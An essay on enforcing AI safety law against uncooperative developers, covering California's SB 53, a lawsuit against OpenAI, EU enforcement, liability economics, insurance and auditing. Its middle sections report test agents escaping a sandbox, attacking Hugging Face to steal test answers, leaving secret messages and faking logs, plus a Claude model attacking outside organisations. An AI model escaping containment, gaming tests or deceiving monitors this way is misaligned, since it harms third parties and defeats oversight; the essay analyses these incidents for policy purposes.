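A company run by successionists could publish a framework stating that it had considered the risk of losing control of its models, found that outcome acceptable, and would never delay a release because of it. The company could then comply fully with its own framework. California's attorney general could argue that the document was not a framework, since the law defines one as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and this document would not mitigate any. That is a good argument against such a blunt document,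 but a firm with competent lawyers would avoid it by making a small commitment. It might promise one short evaluation of each model, followed by a review in which the chief executive could approve the release whatever the result.

Such a company could then release a model that had failed its evaluation and still comply with its framework. The state laws punish broken promises much more clearly than dangerous decisions, so a calculating firm has a reason to make fewer promises.

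In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to assess each new model in four categories of risk (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then broke the law at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI assigned no tiers to the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

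OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that policy it gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, so it was not hiding the model's abilities. The Midas Project objects that the older policy contains no assessment for loss of control.

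If the allegation is right, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. If a court counted each of the four missing ratings for each model separately, the maximum would be $12 million. OpenAI is open to the complaint because it made a specific promise. If its framework had said only that it would "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for a complaint. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

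Publication somewhat discourages weak frameworks, because customers, employees and legislators can read them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop strong commitments. An openly weak framework would also give the government reason for concern about the developer, although the three state laws provide few ways to act on that concern.

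The EU's approach is harder to evade in this way, because a developer can't choose its own duty to reduce risk. A thin plan could be evidence of a violation. But the Commission has to prove that the developer's measures were inadequate, which is harder than showing that a developer skipped a step it had promised to take.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face

State laws require developers to report serious incidents regardless of what the developers have promised, but this duty failed to catch the first major incident of its kind. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents found a software flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to try to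 steal the test answers.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The law's definition may explain why. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Nobody was reported hurt, and Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

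The definition's remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, comes closer to covering the attack. The research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. However, the deception must also show a materially increased risk, and Mission Local says the reporting rules cover incidents outside an evaluation. The agents were taking a test when they escaped. The state treated the attack as outside the law, though arguably the exclusion should end once the agents reach someone else's servers.

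A good reason to leave tests out is that researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to learn how a model might fail, and they might do it less if they had to report every success. A spokesperson for the emergency office said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But developers also handle their newest models during tests, sometimes with safeguards removed. If an escape during a test doesn't have to be reported, a developer faces no penalty for failing to report it, however high the maximum penalty is.

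The same gap also left out incidents at Anthropic and Meta that became public after OpenAI's. Wiener believes that SB 1047, his stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called on California to strengthen SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

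The public learned of the attack because OpenAI announced it on 21 July. OpenAI also chose to let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, which a developer that rejected safety goals could have refused to do. OpenAI limited the groups to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

### California's case against OpenAI

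California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. The suit relies on two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to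 Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI has objected that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned models, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

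The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and California has sued two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each entity, the maximum total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the complaint also alleges deception, and a court might count every misled customer as a separate violation. With 100,000 violations by each entity, the maximum would be $500 million, and ChatGPT has far more users than that. The penalty could be trivial or enormous depending on how the court counts violations, so it is hard for a developer to calculate in advance.

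California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Taking away profits is a weak deterrent when some violations escape notice, and any profit from an internal test of a model the company hadn't yet sold may be hard to find. The request for court orders to change OpenAI's practices could therefore matter more than the money.

The dispute over the subpoena is closer to defiance. California alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by withholding details of the incidents and that it answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. Even if California is right, that would not show that OpenAI would keep refusing after a court ruled against it, as a defiant firm would. Companies often withhold documents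 to limit their liability while accepting that a court can order them to hand over more.

Other plaintiffs have also sued under general laws. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders instead of penalties. By then, at least eight states had also sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children and other users of ChatGPT. Private groups cannot sue under New York's or Illinois's frontier AI laws, so they will need other legal grounds there.

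### The European Union's first steps

On 1 September 2026 the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). These were its first enforcement actions under the new powers.

It then asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a similar incident, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily disclosed documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient, according to an October Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow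 the Act.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its unnamed sources said proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions. Even after opening a formal investigation, the Commission would have to prove a violation before it could impose a fine, and it might then have to defend its decision in court.

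The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, a company that offers models in the EU must consider what might go wrong while building them, including escapes from its own laboratory. The opposing view is that the Act covers only models that companies put on the market, which excludes experimental ones.

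The scope of the exemption matters because an ideologically opposed firm might have no interest in selling its most capable model. If the exemption is broad, such a firm could keep the model in its laboratory and avoid a fine of 3% of turnover. The American state laws go further. California and New York require developers' frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months. But the penalties in these laws are much smaller, and a developer can still write a framework with few requirements.

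Both companies that the Commission is questioning say they want AI to be safe, and both gave it written accounts of the incidents before it asked for them. With a defiant company, the Commission would first have to obtain such an account.

### Daily fines and the future of the state laws

Congress could override the states' rules by passing a federal law, which is called pre-emption. In September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local noted. President Trump signed an executive order in June setting up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, so developers can decline it without breaking any rule.

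Illinois allows a developer to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own act if the state decides that the two are substantially equivalent. This would spare companies from doing the same work twice. Congress could go much further by pre-empting state penalties without creating equivalent federal ones.

On 24 September 2026, US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would add larger penalties. Mills reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

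A daily penalty puts more pressure than a single penalty on a developer that keeps violating the law. Under the bill, a developer that refuses to hand over its test results for another 30 days could owe another $7.5 million, while under a single penalty it would owe nothing more. Legislators setting a daily penalty also don't have to guess how long a violation will last.

The sums are still small beside what a large developer might gain. One continuing violation would cost at most about $91 million a year and would take almost five and a half years to reach $500 million. The hypothetical developer could skip its safety test, release the model, and run the test six months later, paying about $45 million in penalties. By then it would have the sales it broke the rule to get, and possibly the lead over its rivals. The daily penalty would deter more if each missing safeguard counted as a separate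 violation. Twenty violations at once would cost $5 million a day and reach $500 million in 100 days, soon enough to affect a developer's decision about whether to delay a release by several months.

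## Harm larger than the firm can pay for

Legislatures set maximum fines, but damages depend on how much harm the wrongdoer did. If an AI system caused $100 billion of damage, its developer could owe $100 billion, far more than any fine in the current AI laws. But a company can't pay more than it has. Once it is bankrupt, its victims share whatever is left, and any further harm costs it nothing. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so that liability deters it too little.

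### How limited assets reduce care

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm exactly like one that does $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, h the harm an accident would do, and y the firm's assets. Everyone taken together would be best off if the firm minimised:

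x + p(x)h

But if the firm has to pay for any accident it causes and its assets are smaller than the harm, it minimises:

x + p(x)y

Suppose an accident at an AI developer would do $100 billion of harm. The probability of the accident is p(x) = 10/(x + 100), where x is the developer's spending on precautions in millions of dollars. The probability is 10% if the developer spends nothing, and it falls as spending rises.

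| Developer's assets | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $900 million | 1% | $1 billion |
| $25 billion | $400 million | 2% | $2 billion |
| $4 billion | $100 million | 5% | $5 billion |
| $1 billion or less | Nothing | 10% | $10 billion |

The developer with $4 billion spends a ninth of what it should, and an accident is five times as likely as it would be with proper care. Spending another $800 million would reduce the expected harm by $4 billion but the developer's own expected loss by only $160 million.

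Limited assets also distort the decision to start a project. The same developer expects to spend $300 million on care and liability, so it will go ahead with the project if it brings in more than that, even though the expected cost to society is $5.1 billion. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

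The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was less careful than it should have been. In the example, any developer with more than $25 billion would spend the full $900 million, because that would free it from liability. But this depends on a court knowing how much care is enough, which is hard to judge for a kind of AI model nobody has built before.

In Shavell's model, the firm weighs costs and would rather avoid the accident. If the people in control value the forbidden outcome at V, they minimise x + p(x)(y − V), where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of the outcome, and y is the firm's assets. If leaders would give up $5 billion to see that outcome and their company has $4 billion, they gain on balance when it happens, so they would take no care even if care were free.

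### When no court survives

Damages also require a working court and someone left to sue. If q is again the chance that anyone can still collect, the firm minimises x + p(x)qy. In a catastrophe that ended organised government, q would be zero, so a developer worth $2 trillion would be as judgment-proof as one with no assets.

The people running the developer would probably die in such a catastrophe too, which gives most of them a reason to prevent it. But each would be weighing his own life and those of people he cares about, a tiny part of the harm. In the example, a founder who would pay $4 billion to stay alive, and who paid for the precautions himself, would spend only $100 million on them. A founder who thinks a rival is about to build the same system might spend less, because his care would hardly change the chance of disaster. Self-preservation restrains a founder least if he would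 welcome AI successors and considers his own death acceptable.

### Oil wells and toxic waste

Two American studies show what companies do when bankruptcy limits what they can lose, though no industry provides evidence about the end of organised government.

Oil and gas producers in Texas are supposed to plug their wells when they stop using them, because an unplugged well can contaminate groundwater. Many small producers used to go bankrupt instead and leave the state with the bill. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every producer to have a bond, a sum of money that the state could claim if the producer left pollution behind. Nearly all of them bought a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state and can then seek repayment from the producer.

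Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects using the way Texas phased it in. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal date depended only on when the firm had first applied. The timing was therefore unrelated to how safe a producer was, which makes this a stronger design than comparing careful firms with careless ones.

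An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, reports that about 6% of producers left the industry when the rule began to apply to them, on top of the 9% or so that would normally have left that year. The extra exits came to about 12% among the smallest two-fifths of producers, while the largest fifth showed no effect. Producers that left were more likely to have poor environmental records. The smaller producers that stayed cut oil production by about 4% on average. Well blowouts, violations of water-protection rules and the number of firms abandoning unplugged wells all fell sharply.

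The bonds were small. A producer could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond, for which insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% a year, or $250 to $625. Producers with weak finances or bad safety records could be charged more than 10% or 15%, and might also have to put up collateral. A firm that left over a few thousand dollars a year had probably been in business only because others bore its risk. Some that left may have been careful but short of cash, as small producers complained at the time. But most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, so Texas gave up little oil for the improvement.

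The improvement has not solved the problem of abandoned wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American producers often sell low-earning wells to firms with lower revenue, and that wells that are sold are less likely to be plugged. By April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 wells with no solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*, 2026). Bonds elsewhere are often too small as well. The US government's auditor, GAO (2019), judged that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land would probably not cover cleanup costs.

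The other study is about a change that reduced what companies had to pay. Superfund, the American law on toxic waste sites, lets the government make a polluter pay for a clean-up. If the polluter is an insolvent subsidiary, the government may try to collect from the parent company. Some federal appeals courts used to allow this whenever the parent had controlled the subsidiary, or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself.

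*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries' plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions where the narrower rule already applied. Over the next five years, toxic emissions to the ground rose by 5% to 9% more in the regions where parents had gained protection. Plants there also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes aimed at reducing pollution, while output and employment barely changed. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, whose parents benefit most from the protection.

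In Texas, some firms left the market when they had to carry their own risk. After the Bestfoods ruling, by contrast, the estimated increase in closures was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the same plants kept producing the same amount with less care. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be to put its most dangerous training runs into a subsidiary with few assets. Chemical companies may already do something like this. A study described in the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* linked each extra layer of corporate hierarchy to 39% higher toxic emissions, although companies with dirtier businesses may choose to have more layers.

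### Could AI developers pay $20 billion?

Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers would be judgment-proof if a court ordered them to pay $20 billion. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and could gain from laws that make developers buy it. He says the company did not fund the research.

He chose $20 billion because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and passed easily. Imbue, Mistral, Cohere, Scale AI and Anthropic probably failed, because they had modest revenue and owned little that a creditor could sell, though Anthropic's investors might have given it more money. OpenAI was uncertain for the same reason. xAI looked more likely to pass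 because it had a very large supercomputer and Elon Musk's backing.

These results are already out of date for the biggest start-ups. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November 2026. A $20 billion judgment would be little more than 1% of that. OpenAI can probably also pay more than it could in 2025. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd calculated that by July the two companies together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Victims of an accident at xAI might have to prove that its parent company, SpaceX, was liable.

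A developer with a high share price may not have the cash to pay a large judgment. An AI disaster bad enough to produce a $20 billion judgment would probably frighten investors just when the developer needed their money. Smaller developers might fail Trout's test even without a fall in the market.

The test also measures what insurers can cover, not how much harm AI could do. A large enough disaster would make every developer judgment-proof. If an AI-assisted attack killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, nearly six times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

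Trout nonetheless concludes, to his own surprise, that limited assets are not the main reason developers take too little care. Shavell's model includes only the money a firm has now, not its future profits or its leaders' other goals. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. He gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, the temptation to let rivals pay for safety research that helps everyone, and the damage one company's accident does to the whole industry's reputation.

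This is only an intuition about two men, but it is plausible. If having another $80 billion at stake would not change what a founder does, larger damages awards probably wouldn't either. Trout hopes that insurers would change developers' behaviour in other ways, by inspecting them, setting conditions and paying for safety research.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation, to make developers pay for the risk of disasters that no court could compensate. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a far worse one, the developer would also pay for the risk of the worse outcome.

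Suppose that releasing a model creates a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer will never pay it, because it would be bankrupt or there would be no courts. Suppose also that the release has a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. The punitive award is then:

(chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

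This comes to $100 million divided by 0.1, or $1 billion. The developer has a one in ten chance of paying that amount, so its expected payment is $100 million, the same as the expected harm. Becker's condition for fines also divides by the chance of having to pay.

Weil would increase the award when the precautions that could have prevented the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. He would add little or nothing if a chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what he has in mind, since it did limited damage but involved a failure of containment that could do much more harm with a stronger model.

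American law would have to change first. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, a requirement that Weil wants to drop. The Supreme Court has also said that an award more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the small accident did $20 million of harm, a $1 billion award would be 50 times the compensation. The court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe without any past catastrophes as data. An estimate of one in 100,000 would make the award ten times larger than an estimate of one in a million.

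The award is unlikely to deter a firm that doesn't care about bankruptcy, but it might still stop the firm. If the judgment arrives before the catastrophe, creditors can take the firm's chips, and its staff may leave when they stop being paid. This incapacitation would be unintended, and it could fail if appeals lasted for years or a like-minded company bought the model out of bankruptcy. A firm opposed to human safety goals could also work hard to prevent small accidents, since only those lead to awards, and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

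### Compulsory insurance

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would otherwise leave to his victims. A law can require him to buy it, so that he pays for the risk in advance.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that whether compulsory insurance makes a firm more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. Suppose the developer with $4 billion in the earlier example has to buy $20 billion of cover at a price equal to the insurer's expected loss. If the insurer can observe its precautions and lower the premium accordingly, the developer increases its spending on care from $100 million to about $380 million. If the insurer can't observe them, spending on care falls to just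 under $70 million, because paying the premium leaves the developer with less to lose.

Bad insurance, like the second policy, can make a firm less careful and still prevent some dangerous projects. Under that policy, the developer would expect to pay about $1.4 billion in total, mostly in premiums, so it would abandon any project worth less than that. Without insurance, it would go ahead with any project worth more than $300 million.

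Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think AI insurers would probably have limited knowledge of the risks they cover. Their 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI through liability and insurance draws on the record of cyber insurance. According to Trout, they argue that insurers would struggle to tell how risky a particular developer's technology is. Premiums would depend on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the sector that uses its products, so a developer would save little by becoming safer. Insurers could also protect themselves by excluding the worst risks from the policy.

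Trout replies that insurers can insist on specific precautions even when they can't price the risk well. Some cyber insurers refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication. He also argues that even a crude premium would discourage developers from doing too much too fast. Both points are reasonable, but multi-factor authentication is much easier to check than whether a new model will try to deceive its developer. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is strongest when the developer is uncooperative, because the insurer has to rely on a company that doesn't want to be inspected.

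Trout accepts that a badly designed law would achieve little. If it required only about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have no reason to resist it. He would require only the few frontier developers to buy cover. The policies would cover only catastrophic risks, have a limit of at least $2 billion, and could not come from captives. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million of cover unless the industry formed its own insurer or the government forced insurance companies to share the risk.

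A firm that doesn't care about bankruptcy may still care about an insurance premium, because it has to pay before any accident, with cash it needs for chips and salaries. At 10% a year, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million annually. An ideologically opposed firm with rich backers could afford that. It could also refuse to buy the insurance, so the law only works if someone can stop an uninsured firm from operating, as Texas could by refusing to renew a producer's licence.

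Insurers also don't cover harm that the policyholder intends, so if a developer wanted AI to displace humanity, its policy might pay victims nothing. An insurer that knew about this aim would presumably refuse to sell the policy, which would be the most useful thing it could do if the developer couldn't continue without one.

### Money posted in advance

A bond can be cash that the developer deposits with the regulator and gets back if nothing goes wrong. Because the regulator already has the money, the developer can't spend it, move it to another company or delay payment through appeals, as it could if the regulator had to collect a judgment. If a developer had to deposit $1.5 billion at the start and could otherwise earn 20% a year on it, it would lose up to $300 million in returns every year, even if it never broke a rule.

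A deposit would also affect a founder who thinks that courts and money will soon stop mattering, because he would have to give up computing power now. But a company can't deposit more than it can raise, so a deposit doesn't solve the problem of harm that exceeds the company's assets. If the founder values the forbidden outcome more than the deposit, he will accept losing the deposit and go ahead.

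It is also unclear when the regulator should return the deposit. A Texas producer can show that it has plugged its well, but a developer that has published a model's weights can never show that nobody will misuse them. If the regulator kept the deposit forever, it would become a tax.

Cash requirements also exclude firms that should be allowed to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has an expected cost of only $100,000, because an accident is unlikely. If the required deposit were $2 million, an owner who could pay only the $100,000 would have to close, however careful he was. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, because small companies already can't afford to train the largest models.

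### The nuclear industry's shared cover

An accident at an American nuclear plant can cause more harm than its operator can pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments require each operator to buy a fixed amount of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute to the rest, up to a limit for each reactor. Operators owe nothing beyond the insurance and these contributions.

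The limit creates a version of the judgment-proof problem by law. If a similar law capped liability at $20 billion in the earlier example, even the developer with $100 billion would cut its spending on care from $900 million to about $350 million. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on what operators owe does not limit the damage an accident can do. They still see some value in the arrangement, because victims receive money quickly and a cap could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety standards in return.

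Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. The industry also set up a customer-owned mutual insurer to cover operators' own losses. Plants must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums. The institute once helped force out a plant owner's two most senior executives by giving damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation and would like frontier developers to form a mutual. He acknowledges that operators already had liability insurance when Three Mile Island happened, so insurance alone had not prevented it.

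An AI pool would have far fewer members. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $4 billion, so the other four would have a strong interest in how the fifth behaved. Their engineers would also understand its technology better than an ordinary insurer could. But the developers compete, so one might reasonably suspect its rivals of using inspections to slow it down or learn its secrets.

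A member that didn't care about bankruptcy would ignore the pool's incentives, and the other members would still pay four-fifths of its losses while it kept everything it wanted from the project. They could raise its premiums or expel it, but expulsion would only take away its insurance. The nuclear institute's threats work partly because the federal regulator can shut down a plant, and an AI pool would need someone who could shut down a data centre.

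## Detecting violations at a firm that will not cooperate

Fines and damages deter a firm only if someone is likely to find out what it did. Anyone can sample a river that a factory pollutes, but a developer trains its models inside its own data centre, so outsiders may not notice if it skips a safety test or ignores a bad result. The developer can also use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it.

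The hypothetical developer that gains $500 million by skipping a test faces an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, so it complies if it thinks the chance of paying is above one in three. Even if the Commission could prove nine in ten of the violations it noticed and win nine in ten of the appeals, it would have to notice 41% of violations to deter the developer. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies come to light, although those companies must publish accounts and hire auditors. At that rate, the expected fine is about $400 million, so the developer would still gain by skipping the test.

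A regulator has four main sources of information about a developer, and an unwilling firm controls some of them much more than others.

| Source | What a regulator can learn from it | What an unwilling firm controls |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own reports | Anything the firm knows | What it looks for, writes down and sends |
| Outside auditors | Whatever they get to see | Often the choice of auditor, the access and the next contract |
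| Employees | Plans, hidden results, orders to ignore a problem | Whom it hires, how many of them know, and how it treats those who talk |
| Chips and electricity | The size and place of a project | Fairly little, if other companies supply them |

### Reports from the developer itself

State laws on frontier AI rely mainly on what developers write about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise. They then disclose the evidence for the government to check. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

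A developer can only report what it knows. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims that it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face when Hugging Face told it, days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI has since built new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the episode. So a company that wanted to detect such a breach apparently could have done so.

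A duty to report can even discourage monitoring. If a developer has to report every escape it notices but faces no penalty for those it misses, each extra monitor makes it more likely to have something embarrassing to report. A legislature can also require monitoring, but then someone has to check that the monitors work.

Self-reports are still of some use against an unwilling firm. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that wants to hide a failed test may have to lie in writing. The lie is a second violation and may be easier to prove than the first, but only if other evidence, such as an employee's account or a document, contradicts it.

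### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996 the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not serve the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

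Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

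Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant. When the engineers measured the same kind of plants, 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same season reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from more honest auditors taking the new jobs.

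The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell whether random assignment, the central fund, the repeat checks or the bonuses had the largest effect. Honest audits would also have changed less if nobody had been willing to act on them. Plants had reason to fear this regulator, because about a tenth of them had temporarily lost their water or electricity as a punishment in the year before the trial.

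The new rules also did nothing about plants that stayed out of the system. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under both the old and new rules. Some of those plants had closed or disputed that the law covered them, while others risked a penalty. The reform dealt with dishonest auditors, so it doesn't address a defiant firm that objects to being audited at all.

### Why random inspections found little

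The regulator in Gujarat also sent its own inspectors, and a parallel experiment doubled how often they visited some plants, chosen at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly.

When the inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on the ones they suspected. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while the ones that looked dirtiest might get ten. Random visits mostly went to plants where there was less to find. In simulations based on the experiment, visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The regulator still had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

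There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could visit all of them every week. But a large developer may run thousands of experiments, and an inspector who picked some at random would mostly see ordinary engineering. She needs to know which run to ask about, and an uncooperative firm won't tell her.

Random checks do have the advantage that a firm cannot avoid them by looking innocent. In Gujarat, most of the plants that looked suspicious deserved suspicion, but an ideologically opposed developer that was biding its time might not look suspicious.

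### Volkswagen and the test its cars recognised

Volkswagen shows how long a large company can deceive a regulator that tests its products. For about seven years, until September 2015, it sold diesel cars with software that recognised the pattern of an official emissions test. The software switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test, so on the road the cars emitted many times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

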